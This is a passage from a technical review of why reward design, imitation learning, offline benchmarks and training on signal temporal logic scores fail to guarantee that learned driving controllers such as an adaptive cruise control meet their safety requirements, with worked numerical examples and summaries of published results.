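The same trade can occur between any two terms in the sum, such as safety and comfort. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes a way to look for such trades before training. Designers write the reward as an automaton with separate scores for safety, comfort and progress, and combine it with a model of the vehicle. They then use UPPAAL, a program that systematically explores the behaviours of a model, to test statements about the reward, such as that the other scores can't compensate for a loss in the safety score, or that the comfort score falls when the car accelerates or turns at more than 80 per cent of its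 maximum. If a statement is false, the program returns a counterexample, which the designers can use to correct the reward. This takes little effort compared with training a network and then working out why it drives badly. The problem of averages remains, however, since training can still accept a rare bad run in return for many slightly faster ones.

### Discounting

So far every step has counted equally. With a discount factor, a violation counts for less the later it happens, whereas under the STL formula its timing within the run makes no difference. In an example with the same two controllers, ten steps a second and γ = 0.99, the fast controller is too close for three seconds of every 50-second run. If these are the first three seconds, a penalty of 0.64 per step is enough for the cautious controller to score higher. If they are the last three, the penalty has to be 72, over a hundred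 times as much.

How much this discounting matters depends on how far ahead the controller has to act. The training algorithm also evaluates actions taken later in the run, and at the 46th second a violation in the 48th still carries most of its penalty. Discounting is a problem when the controller can prevent a violation only by acting long before it occurs. In the cruise control, braking from 30 m/s to a standstill at 3 m/s² takes ten seconds. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a penalty keeps more than a third of its value over that time. For a plant that responds over several minutes, the same γ and step rate would reduce the penalty to almost nothing.

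### Why a cleverer reward does not solve the problem

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that no discounted reward, even one with memory, avoids these difficulties in general. They consider a process with finitely many states and actions, which the designer knows. The designer does not know the transition probabilities, that is, how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The requirement is either to stay safe forever or to reach a goal eventually, with no time limit. They show that for some processes, whatever discounted reward the designer chooses, there are transition probabilities for which the controller with the highest reward is not the one most likely to meet the requirement. They prove this for reaching a goal and note that the proof is easy to adapt to safety.

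A numerical version for safety makes the idea clearer. Suppose a car can drive in one of two ways. With method A, there is a 1 per cent risk of a violation at the very start and no risk afterwards. With method B, the risk is 1 in 100,000 at every step. The reward is 1 for each step until the first violation and 0 from then on. With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, the figures are:

| | Method A | Method B |
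|---|---|---|
| Average discounted reward | 99.0 | 99.9 |
| Probability of no violation in 50 seconds | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| Probability of no violation in one hour | 0.990 | 0.698 |
| Probability of no violation ever | 0.990 | 0 |

Method B gets the higher reward, although it is certain to end in a violation eventually. A discount factor of 0.9995 would give A the higher reward. But if B's risk of a violation were 1 in a million per step, B would again get the higher reward, and it would still be certain to fail eventually.

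This happens with any discounted reward. If the risk in B were zero, B would be the right choice, so the reward has to rank B above A by some margin. The discounted total depends almost entirely on the early steps, so a tiny risk per step hardly changes it. The ranking therefore stays the same when the risk rises from zero to a tiny value, even though the probability of staying safe forever drops from 1 to 0. Alur and colleagues describe earlier translations from temporal logic to reward that work once a parameter such as the discount factor is close enough to 1, but how close depends on the unknown transition probabilities, as in the example.

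In a second result, the designer may change the process as well as the reward, for instance by adding memory or extra states. The training algorithm must be able to simulate the new process without knowing the probabilities, and each step of the new process may use at most one step of the original. Since training practically never finds the exact optimum, the translation should also ensure that a controller that is nearly optimal for the reward is nearly optimal for the requirement. Alur and colleagues call such a translation "robust" (a sense unrelated to the STL score) and prove that none exists from safety to discounted reward.

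The proof compares two processes whose transition probabilities differ very slightly. The designer doesn't know the probabilities and must therefore use the same translation for both. With discounted rewards, such a small difference barely changes the totals, so the best controller for one translated process is nearly the best for the other. If the translation were robust, the same would be true of the original processes. But Alur and colleagues construct a pair in which every controller that is best for one process is certain to violate the requirement in the other, which contradicts this.

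### How much training would be enough

Alur and colleagues prove that no training algorithm, even one that learns directly from the requirement instead of from a discounted reward, can give a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee for all safety requirements. PAC is the usual standard for a guarantee. The user chooses a tolerance and a confidence level, and the algorithm must deliver, with that confidence, a controller whose probability of meeting the requirement is within the tolerance of the best possible. The number of training steps may depend on the tolerance, the confidence and the size of the process, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

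Two roads can look alike even though the left lane is perfectly safe on one and the right lane is perfectly safe on the other. On each road, the other lane carries a risk of 1 in a million per step. Over unlimited time, the controller has to choose the safe lane, so no controller does well on both roads. After 10,000 training steps, the algorithm has only about a 1 per cent chance of having seen the event that distinguishes them. However long it trains, a small enough risk causes the same problem.

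Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, determine exactly which requirements have this problem. They use linear temporal logic (LTL), an older relative of STL that works with true-or-false conditions and discrete steps. A formula is finitary if a fixed number of steps is always enough to tell whether a run satisfies it. Yang and colleagues prove that an algorithm with a PAC guarantee exists for a formula if and only if the formula is finitary. "Always safe" and "eventually at the goal" are not finitary, so no algorithm can give the guarantee for them. This holds even if the algorithm can try any action in any state, which isn't possible with a car on a test track.

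They also give a lower bound on the number of samples N. Let w be the probability per step of the event that distinguishes the two processes, and δ the permitted probability that the algorithm fails to deliver a good controller. Then

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − w)

With δ = 0.1, this gives about 1,600 samples for w = 1 in 1,000 and about 1.6 million for w = 1 in a million. Because w is not known in advance, nobody can tell whether a given amount of training was enough. Yang and colleagues also ran several existing algorithms on small examples. In one example, they varied w from 0.1 to 0.001 and allowed between 10 and 100,000 samples. The number of samples needed to get a near-optimal controller with 90 per cent probability rose steeply as w fell.

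Yang and colleagues list ways around the result. For instance, if the engineers know the smallest transition probability in the process, they can get a guarantee, because the distinguishing event can't be arbitrarily rare. They can also accept an algorithm that reports how close to optimal its controller is, although it may report only that the controller could be as bad as possible.

### Requirements with a time limit

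The cruise-control formula covers only 50 seconds, or 500 steps, after which it is clear whether a run has passed. At the level of these steps, the formula is therefore finitary, and the impossibility results do not apply to it. A reward can also express the formula exactly. A reward machine tracks the time and whether a violation has occurred, and gives a reward of 1 at the end of a run without violations and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the average of this reward equals the probability of meeting the formula. Yang and colleagues use a similar construction to show that finitary formulas are learnable.

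In practice, this gives the network only one piece of feedback for every 500 commands, and the reward is almost always 1 once violations become rare. A parked car also gets a perfect score. Designers who want the car to drive, or want training to go faster, add terms for speed and comfort, which brings back the weighted sum. Some researchers use the STL score as the reward instead, which at least distinguishes a narrow miss from a wide one. The PAC guarantee applies to processes with finitely many states, but a car's gap and speed vary continuously. It also guarantees only a controller close to the best possible one, so if the best one violates the requirement in 1 run out of 10, the trained one may too.

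The time limit also has to suit how people use the car. In the comparison of methods A and B, B is better over 50 seconds and far worse over an hour, which contains 72 such periods. An engineer who shortens the requirement to make it learnable could choose the controller that is more dangerous on a normal drive.

### Averaging over unlimited time

One alternative to discounting is the limit-average reward, the average reward per step as the run grows infinitely long. If the reward is 1 for each step until the first violation and 0 afterwards, method A gets 0.99 and B gets 0, which are exactly their probabilities of staying safe forever. Alur and colleagues show that limit-average rewards work in general for safety and for reaching a goal, but they leave open whether such rewards can express every LTL formula.

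*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that a long-run average reward can express an ω-regular requirement on the whole run, provided the reward has memory. The paper shows why memory is necessary with the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that visits once and then stays elsewhere ends up repeating the same move as a car that never visits. If the reward depends only on the current move, both cars have the same average reward, because a single visit has no effect on an infinite average. A reward machine that counts the visits can give them different averages.

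The general construction also has to remember every transition the system has made so far, because the designer does not know in advance which ones are possible. This makes the reward machine exponentially large. To learn a controller from this machine, the paper proposes an algorithm that solves a series of discounted problems with discount factors ever closer to 1. With probability 1, every controller from some round onwards is optimal. But by the 2021 theorems, no algorithm can bound the number of rounds needed for all processes, so an engineer can't tell when to stop training.

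### Rewards that researchers have used for driving

The theorems concern the worst case, and one might expect careful designers to do well enough in practice. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined this for 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, mostly from leading conferences and journals. They studied ten of them in detail and corresponded with the researchers to fill in missing information. They developed eight checks for a reward function:

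| Check | What Knox and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Does the reward hint at how to drive instead of measuring results? | clearly in 13 of 19 publications |
| Does it rank runs as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards rank a crash above staying parked |
| How much risk does it tolerate? | in all 9, more than a drunk teenage driver poses |
| Can the car exploit a loophole? | no blatant cases, one subtle one |
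| Is something important missing? | no count; passenger comfort is an example |
| Does it count the same thing twice? | no count; collisions and repair costs could overlap |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | yes, in all 8 cases where they described the process |
| Is the description of the task complete? | in 1 of 10 publications |

Failing one of the first four checks means that the reward has a flaw, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

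Some rewards are hints about how to drive, such as penalties for changing lanes or straying from the middle of the road. These habits are sensible, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian. Researchers call such hints reward shaping, and known methods can add them without changing which controllers are optimal. None of the eight closely studied publications that used shaping separated the hints from the actual goal or discussed a guarantee that the optimal controllers would stay the same. Shaping also caused the subtle loophole in the table, where a racing car failed to take the best line because its reward encouraged it to stay in the centre of the track.

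Knox and colleagues checked whether each reward ranks a car that never leaves its parking space above one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They could calculate this for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those ranked the crashing car higher. One of the seven gives a car 5 points every tenth of a second at a speed of 5 m/s and deducts 10 points for a collision, so two tenths of a second of driving roughly offsets a crash. Another, from the developers of the driving simulator CARLA, gives 1 point per metre of progress. A car that crashes after 500 m earns 500 points on the way and loses a tiny fraction of a point for the collision damage. One of the seven was for a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say it would be unfair to judge it by the standards of real traffic.

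A reward that passes this test can still favor driving even when crashes are far too frequent. Knox and colleagues calculate the crash rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same on average. The same method works for the example with the fast controller. With a penalty of 278, a run earns 48.3 without a violation and about −786 with one, while a parked car earns 0. Driving fast therefore scores higher on average than staying parked as long as fewer than 1 run in 17 contains a violation.

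For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash. None of the nine rewards required a lower crash rate than that. Under the strictest, from a system for driving through crowds called LeTS-Drive, driving still scores higher than parking for a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers. The exact figure is uncertain because the appendix gives the total for a crash as −515.71, but the terms it lists add up to about −2,342. By the same method, the tolerated collision rate is one per 0.2 km with the printed total and about one per kilometre with the corrected total, both far too high to be acceptable.

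The trained cars may have crashed less often than these results allow. A completed drive usually earns more reward than one that ends in a crash, so a low penalty can be enough where the car gives up little reward to avoid a collision. The calculations also rest on assumptions about route lengths and speeds, and the publications describe research projects from 2017 to 2020, not products. The audit does show that a designer can't tell how much risk a penalty permits from its size alone. The permitted risk also depends on how quickly the car earns back the lost points, so a deduction of 10 or 100 points can be less severe than it looks.

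Knox and colleagues discuss the argument that crash penalties must be low, because a car penalized heavily for every crash early in training learns to stand still. They agree that this can happen, and suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. Someone still has to decide that value. Knox and colleagues propose expressing all the reward terms in money, which would at least give them a common unit. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. A penalty set this way would be defensible, but enough reward from the other terms could still outweigh it.

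Nobody seems to have replicated the audit or published a reply to it. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers some of the same topics and finds that many driving rewards still express safety only as a fixed penalty for a collision. With such a reward, a car that misses another by a few centimetres scores as well on safety as one that keeps its distance. The review adds that standards such as ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 contain no definition of safety that designers could turn into a reward.

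## Why accurate imitation and accurate perception do not make the system safe

Imitation learning needs no reward, so it avoids the difficulties of designing one. But a network that copies its teacher almost perfectly in training may still violate a requirement that the teacher meets, because training measures the copying error only in situations the teacher got into. Once the network is in control, its own commands determine which situations arise.

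### How small errors compound

Lyu and colleagues trained their cruise-control networks on a teacher that met the safety requirement in every recorded drive, so the training data contain no example of what to do when the car is too close to the vehicle ahead. If a slightly wrong command from the network brings the car too close, its next command may be even less accurate and take the car further from the situations in the teacher's drives.

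Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much damage this can do. Suppose a run has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total. Let ε be the probability that the network's command differs from the teacher's, averaged over the states the teacher visits. Then

J(network) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

For ε = 0.001 and a run of T = 500 steps, the extra cost can be as high as 250, equivalent to failing at half of all steps. If each error affected only the step at which it happened, the extra cost would be at most Tε = 0.5.

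The square of T appears because an early error can spoil the whole run. In the worst case, the network makes all its errors at the first step. An average error rate of 0.001 over 500 steps then means that it errs at the first step in half of its runs, and if each of those runs goes wrong from start to finish, the average cost is 0.5 × 500 = 250. If errors are equally likely at every step and a single error still spoils the rest of the run, 39 per cent of runs contain an error and the average cost is about 107.

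Many plants recover more easily from control errors. When a cruise control brakes a little too much, the gap to the car ahead widens, and the network can close it with commands like those in its training data. That may be why Lyu and colleagues' networks passed their first 100 random tests.

The bound also treats any difference between two commands as an error, so it doesn't apply directly to accelerations, which practically never match exactly. The effect of acceleration errors depends heavily on whether they cancel out. An error of 0.1 m/s² at every step gives a mean squared error of 0.01, whether or not its sign changes. If the sign changes at every step, the error shifts the car by only about 5 cm in ten seconds. If the sign stays the same and nothing corrects the error, the car ends up 5 m from where it should be.

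### Dataset aggregation

One remedy is to collect training data in the situations the network itself reaches. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, turned this into an algorithm called dataset aggregation, or DAgger. The teacher drives first, and a network learns from the recordings. Then the network drives, and the teacher supplies the command it would have given at each step. The algorithm adds these commands to the data, trains a new network on all the data, and repeats the process with the new network.

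DAgger was tested on a racing game in which the kart can fall off the track. When the network learned only from a human expert's laps, more laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were much alike and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, which added one lap per round, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

According to the theory, this helps when the teacher can recover quickly from the network's errors. Let ε now be the error rate in the states the network itself visits, and let u be the most that one wrong command can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uTε. If the teacher can undo any error within a second, or ten steps, u is at most 10 and the extra cost is at most 5 instead of 250. If a single error can make a crash unavoidable, u can be almost as large as T, and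 the advantage disappears.

DAgger requires the teacher to label every state the network visits. For a cruise control whose teacher is a program, this takes only computing time, but a human teacher would have to name the right acceleration for a car she isn't controlling. DAgger also lets imperfect networks drive during training, which is dangerous outside a simulator. The number of rounds needed for its guarantee grows roughly in proportion to the length of the run. The guarantee covers average performance relative to the teacher, so the network can still fail in rare situations that never came up in training, or wherever the teacher fails.

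### Recorded drives against closed-loop simulation

Researchers often judge a driving network by comparing its output with recordings of an expert. This is called open-loop evaluation, because the network's output does not affect what happens next. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) examined how well this method predicts actual driving. They trained 45 networks to steer from camera images in the CARLA simulator and compared each network's steering error on recordings with the share of trips it completed. Among the better half of the networks, the correlation was only 0.39, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation. Two networks had similar errors, but one completed most trips and the other crashed in every trial, typically because it got a turn wrong.

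The correlation rose to 0.77 when the recordings included images from two cameras that pointed left and right. These images resemble what the front camera would record if the car had strayed from the expert's path, so the result fits the theory of compounding errors.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) went further and found a negative correlation between the open-loop and closed-loop scores of planners, programs that plot the car's path for the next few seconds, in the simulator nuPlan. The open-loop score measures how close the planned path is to the human driver's recorded path, and the closed-loop score covers collisions, progress, comfort and similar results. Both run from 0 to 100. One of the planners was the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a decades-old car-following rule that computes an acceleration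 from the car's speed and the gap to the car ahead, much as a cruise control does.

| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| IDM | 38 | 77 |
| IDM with a tenth of the maximum acceleration | 48 | 54 |
| Learned planner | 86 | 54 |
| Improved IDM | 42 | 92 |
| Improved IDM with a learned correction | 84 | 92 |

The last two rows show that the open-loop score can have little to do with driving. The learned correction doubles the score but leaves the driving unchanged, because it alters only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead, and the simulated car's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan.

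The other cars in the simulation also follow IDM, which *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) says may give the IDM planner an unfair advantage. This can't explain much of the difference, because IDM still scored 76 when the other cars repeated their recorded movements.

### The benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Newer open-loop tests try to measure consequences instead of distance. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a benchmark in which the planner plans once, and a simple simulation carries out the plan for four seconds. The score is

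collisions × road × (5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort + 5 × progress) / 12

where each term lies between 0 and 1. Leaving the road makes the whole score zero, and so does a serious collision that is the car's fault.

*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) added a second stage for the benchmark's next version. In this stage, the planner also receives pre-rendered images of the scene from other positions the car might have reached, up to 2 m to either side of the human driver's path. The final score gives most weight to the positions closest to where the planner's first plan ended. Across 83 planners, the two-stage score had a correlation of 0.89 with closed-loop results, compared with 0.83 for a single stage and almost none for distance from the recorded path. However, the closed-loop runs lasted only eight seconds, less than the ten seconds the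 car in the cruise-control example takes to brake from 30 m/s to a standstill.

Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the 2018 study with 82 models on longer and harder routes in CARLA. Two error measures that had reached correlations of about 0.65 in 2018 now had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score. Giving more weight to the recordings on which a network is uncertain produced a correlation of 0.69. They estimated this uncertainty by running the network several times with random neurons switched off and measuring how much its output varied. Using a group of networks instead of the random switching produced a correlation of 0.80. However, many of the 82 models are the same network at different stages of training, so they are not fully independent. When a small remote-controlled car drove longer routes outdoors, the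 unweighted error predicted the driving score better.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published NAVSIM scores with results from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark with 220 short routes in CARLA. The rank correlation was 0.90 across eight planners. For distance from the recorded path, the paper reports a correlation of −0.36 across seven planners, but the figures in its table give −0.14. A correlation of −1 would mean that a smaller error always goes with better driving. With so few planners, neither −0.36 nor −0.14 is distinguishable from zero.

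The 0.90 is less reassuring for safety than it looks because in the Bench2Drive driving score, as in a reward, progress can make up for a crash. The score multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor for each infraction, which is 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. A car that causes one such collision and still reaches its destination gets 60 out of 100. Progress was also the part of the NAVSIM score that best predicted the driving score, with a correlation of 0.83. The collision part had a correlation of only 0.45, partly because all eight planners had similar collision scores, between 97.8 and 99.5.

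SafeDrive, the planner with the best collision score, came fifth of eight in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but that explanation is doubtful because they also say that the version of the benchmark used for this comparison counts slow driving separately. The planner with the highest driving score, 89, completed 70 per cent of the routes without an infraction, so it would fail the other 30 per cent under a requirement that forbids any infraction.

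It therefore helps to look at each part of a closed-loop score separately. *WorkIng* (2026) tested two planners in simulated motorway work zones and found driving scores only 0.02 apart on a scale from 0 to 1. One planner got further by driving more aggressively, and the other committed fewer infractions for the distance it covered. A test on recordings can't reveal this difference, because the recording fixes how far the car gets.

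### Perception errors that matter to braking

Offline scores for perception networks usually average over all the objects in a collection of images. Such an average can count a missed car 150 m away the same as one braking 50 m ahead. Two detectors that each miss 1 car in 100 then get the same score, even if one misses only cars too far away to matter.

Safety also depends on the timing of perception errors. Suppose both cars in the cruise-control example drive at 25 m/s and the detector loses the lead car for one second, or ten consecutive measurements. The controller treats the road as clear and accelerates at 2 m/s². Ignoring the lag, the gap shrinks by 1 m and the higher speed requires 2.8 m more distance, so the safety margin falls by 3.8 m. If the ten missed measurements instead occur singly, several seconds apart, the average accuracy is the same, but each reduces the margin by about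 0.3 m and the controller can recover in between.

A metric can instead weight errors by their effect on the planner, for example by running the planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, then measuring how much the plan changes. For an ego car at 25 m/s, missing a lead car 150 m ahead changes nothing, since the cruise control would accelerate towards its set speed anyway. If the lead car is 44 m ahead, missing it makes the cruise control accelerate when it should brake, changing the planned acceleration by up to 5 m/s².

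*Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) proposed scoring detections by their influence on the planner. Non-experts agreed with this score significantly more often than with existing detection metrics. *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) calculated how sensitive the car's plan is to each road user and applied a stricter standard to detections of the road users that matter most. A detector that made mistakes only on irrelevant objects would keep the same score, but the Megvii detector's score got worse.

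These metrics depend on the quality of the planner used to compute them. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner, and that engineers should verify the planner first. If the planner ignored cyclists, a detector that missed every cyclist would still get a perfect score. Comparing plans at a single moment also misses how errors compound over time. Average scores do carry some information. Aich and colleagues cite work by Schreier and others in which a standard detection score correlated better with driving performance in the CARLA simulator than other offline metrics did.

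### Learned models of the plant

In model-based reinforcement learning, a network learns to predict the plant's next state from the current state and command, and the controller plans or trains with these predictions. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) showed experimentally in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that more accurate one-step predictions do not always correlate with better control. They called this problem objective mismatch.

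Suppose one model of the ego car mispredicts its acceleration by 0.1 m/s² at every step, for a mean squared error of 0.01. Another is exact except under full braking, where it predicts a deceleration of 3 m/s² but the car achieves only 2. If full braking makes up 1 in 200 steps of the data, the second model's mean squared error is 0.005, half as large. But if the car is closing in on a slower one at 10 m/s, a controller using the second model calculates that it needs 16.7 m to match the slower car's speed, when it actually needs 25 m. With the first model, the calculated distance would be wrong by at most about 1.3 m.

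Optimisation can make this worse. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) points out that it may lead a controller to the few states in which an accurate model is wrong. If the model overestimates the brakes, driving closer appears harmless, but it makes the controller brake hard more often. With camera images, the model can also use its limited capacity on the wrong details. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a model that learns to predict the background instead of small moving objects because the background fills more pixels.

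Lambert and colleagues suggest giving some training data more weight. Eysenbach and colleagues train the model and the controller together on a single objective, a lower bound on the expected reward. This aligns the model with the reward, but the reward still has to express the safety requirement. According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), the mismatch is often acceptable for a single task because the model only has to be accurate in the states the controller visits. This no longer holds when the environment changes, for instance when the road gets icy.

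### When offline scores are useful

Offline scores are still worth using. A closed-loop evaluation in CARLA takes hours per planner, the driving score of the same planner varies by about 5 points between runs, and simulated traffic can be unrealistic. Tests on recordings are fast and repeatable, and they use real sensor data. Engineers who have to compare hundreds of versions of a network would find it hard to work without them.

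Wang and colleagues report a finding from Waymo, the self-driving car company, that within one family of networks the closed-loop failure rate follows a power law in the open-loop error. This relation does not hold between different designs, so an offline score is more trustworthy for deciding whether more training data helped than for choosing between two unrelated planners.

The test data should include states away from the expert's path, as the side-camera and rendered images do. The length of the drive also matters. *NAVSIM* results agreed better with closed-loop results when the researchers shortened the closed-loop runs from 15 seconds to 4, the length of a NAVSIM plan, as one would expect if errors compound. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, recommends supporting any claim about a planner with at least one test on real recordings and one in reactive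 closed-loop simulation.

Even a high correlation shows only that the score ranks planners in roughly the right order, not how often any of them violates a requirement. If one cruise control gets too close to the lead car in 1 drive out of 100 and another in 1 out of 10,000, they differ in a few moments when the lead car brakes hard. In a collection of ordinary drives, where such moments are rare, the two could have almost the same score.

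## Training the network on the specification itself

Step rewards, imitation errors and offline scores are all substitutes for the requirement. An STL formula gives every run a score, so engineers can train the network on that score instead. But the score is a single number for the whole run, which makes it hard to work out which of several hundred commands to change. Researchers have several methods for dealing with this, but most of them prove little about the finished controller.

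### Robustness as the reward

The most direct method simulates a full run of the closed loop, computes the robustness, and uses it as the only reward for reinforcement learning. The designer doesn't have to balance penalties against speed, and the algorithm requires only a simulator.

In the cruise control, however, the network issues 500 commands before it receives a score, and that score is the smallest margin at any moment in the run. The MathWorks simulation starts with a margin of 2 m, so no run can score more than 2. A controller that drops back to a margin of 5 m gets the same score as one that stays at 2 m throughout. If the car comes too close, the score measures only the worst moment, not the other 499.

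The score also depends on history. If the margin fell to −1 m in the tenth second, the run can't score more than −1, however well the car drives afterwards. In another run with no earlier violation, the car may be in exactly the same situation at the 30th second, but good braking can still change the score. Standard algorithms assume that the current state is enough to predict future reward, so they get contradictory values for the same input. For a plain "always" formula, it helps to give the network the lowest margin so far as an extra input. The rule about recovery within five seconds needs more memory. Giving the network the last five seconds of gaps and speeds adds 100 numbers to its input, and a longer time limit needs proportionally more.

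A high average score can also hide violations. Suppose controller A scores 1 in every run, while controller B scores 5 in eight runs out of ten and −5 in the other two. B has the higher average, 3 against 1, although it violates the requirement in a fifth of its runs. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) avoids maximising the average robustness for this reason.

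Meng, Chen and Fan (2025), in *TGPO*, trained a simulated point robot with robustness as the only reward, on ten tasks that required it to reach, stay in or avoid certain regions at certain times. The robot succeeded in 11.7 per cent of tests, even though its network received the time and a record of its progress as inputs. This plain method is therefore mainly an option for short runs and simple formulas.

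### Gradients through a smoothed score

Reinforcement learning finds out by trial which commands help. If engineers have a differentiable model of the plant, a program can instead calculate how each of the network's weights affects the final score, through the commands, the plant's states and the margins, and then adjust the weights to raise that score. Meng and Fan (2023) train controllers this way in *Signal Temporal Logic Neural Predictive Control*.

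The minimum causes trouble here too, because its derivative is 1 for the smallest margin and 0 for all the others. Meng and Fan therefore replace it with a smooth approximation, the log-sum-exp soft minimum:

softmin(x₁, …, xₙ) = −(1/k) ln(e^(−k x₁) + … + e^(−k xₙ))

Every margin now has some influence on the result, and smaller margins have more. The number k sets the sharpness, and a larger k gives the smallest margin a greater share of the influence. At k = 0.1, the margins of 5, 5 and −1 in the first cruise-control table have 26, 26 and 48 per cent of the influence. At k = 1, the margin of −1 has more than 99 per cent.

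A small k spreads the signal over more of the run but distorts the score. If all n margins are equal, the soft minimum is too low by ln(n)/k, which is also the largest possible error. For margins of 0.5, where the true score is 0.5 and the run passes, it gives:

| Sharpness k | 3 margins of 0.5 | 500 margins of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.60 | −5.71 |
| 10 | 0.39 | −0.12 |
| 500 | 0.498 | 0.488 |

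With three margins, k = 10 is enough to give the right sign, but with 500 margins it isn't. Meng and Fan use k = 500. In a simulation where cars at junctions had to obey stop signs and traffic lights without hitting the car ahead, accuracy was 0.54 at k = 1, 0.95 at k = 10 and about 0.96 from k = 100 upwards.

For "always" and "and", the error is on the safe side, since the soft minimum is never higher than the true one. For "eventually" and "or", the error is on the unsafe side, since the soft maximum can be higher than the true one. For example, three margins of −0.5 have a true maximum of −0.5 but a soft maximum of +0.60 at k = 1. The smoothed score for a formula such as the recovery rule can therefore be positive even when a run fails, so engineers should use the exact score for the final check.

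Meng and Fan also cap each run's score at 0.5, so making good runs even better does not raise the average. With this cap, controller A from the earlier example averages 0.5 and controller B −0.6, so A now scores higher. If the average over the training set reaches the cap and the score is exact, every run in that set passes. However, too low a cap can reduce accuracy on new starting states. This accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.79 when Meng and Fan set the cap to zero, so that training stopped improving a run as soon as it just passed.

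### Metres against metres per second

Because the units can change which condition sets the cruise control's score, they also affect what the network learns. Consider two runs that both pass:

| | Smallest gap margin | Smallest speed margin | Score with m/s | Score with km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 4 m | 2 m/s (7.2 km/h) | 2 | 4 |
| Run B | 3 m | 3 m/s (10.8 km/h) | 3 | 3 |

Training can favour one controller if the engineers write the speed in metres per second and another if they write it in kilometres per hour. Whether being 3 m too close counts as a worse violation than being 2 m/s too fast also depends on the units. Engineers can divide each margin by a typical value, such as 10 m for the gap and 2 m/s for the speed. This makes the weighting explicit, but they still have to decide how many metres are worth one metre per second.

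### Where gradients work

In Meng and Fan's six tasks, the gradient method was about as good as the best reinforcement learning method when the plant or the formula was simple. It did better on a ship that had to return to the middle of a river within a time limit, a robot that had to recharge its battery, and a robot arm. The planned paths had 10 to 25 steps of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds each, so they lasted at most five seconds, half the time the cruise control needs to stop from full speed. Over long runs, the gradients can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control.

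The method also needs a plant with smooth dynamics. In the *TGPO* comparison, a gradient method performed well on a robot arm, did much worse on a quadrotor and failed completely on a four-legged robot. Meng and colleagues suspect that the simulator's approximate gradients did not match the legged robot's real dynamics, which aren't differentiable.

Even where gradients work, Meng and Fan acknowledge that their training cannot guarantee that the network satisfies the formula. When they moved and enlarged the obstacles on the river beyond anything in the training data, the network alone kept only 6 per cent of the test runs safe.

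### Reward machines that remember progress

A reward machine gives the network the memory it lacks. The counter described earlier for the recovery rule is a hand-made example, and Bozkurt and colleagues derive such machines from STL formulas. For the recovery rule, the machine starts a new timer at every step where the gap is too short. A timer ends in an accepting state if the gap recovers before the timer reaches five seconds, and in a rejecting state otherwise. The network receives the timers as extra inputs, so its output can depend on how much time is left.

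The reward at each step is a small number r multiplied by the share of the machine's weight that is in accepting states. The share also reflects how close the system is to a boundary. In one example, a robot has to stay between positions 3 and 5, and r is 0.1. At position 3.1, the machine treats the robot as 60 per cent inside and 40 per cent outside. Half of the 40 per cent goes to a new timer, and the reward falls from 0.1 to 0.08, so the network receives a lower reward before the robot leaves the region.

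With suitable discounting, the rewards of an endless run add up to at most 1. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a controller with an average total of exactly 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. However, an average total of 0.95 doesn't mean that 95 per cent of runs pass. The reward averages over the timers, so one timer that runs out may lower the total only slightly even though it makes the whole run fail. A test also can't establish a total of exactly 1, because even a flawless run of 500 steps collects only 0.993 with r = 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99. For formulas without a time limit, the impossibility theorems still rule out a general guarantee that training will find such a controller.

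Bozkurt and colleagues tested the machines on a simulated cart with a pole, three robot arms and a robotic hand. In each case, a position had to rise above 3 and then fall below −3 without leaving the range from −6 to 6. In the harder version, it also had to return to the middle within 30 steps of each visit to a target. The baselines received the STL score as a reward at every step. For memory, they used either the last 5, 50 or 500 observations or a recurrent network.

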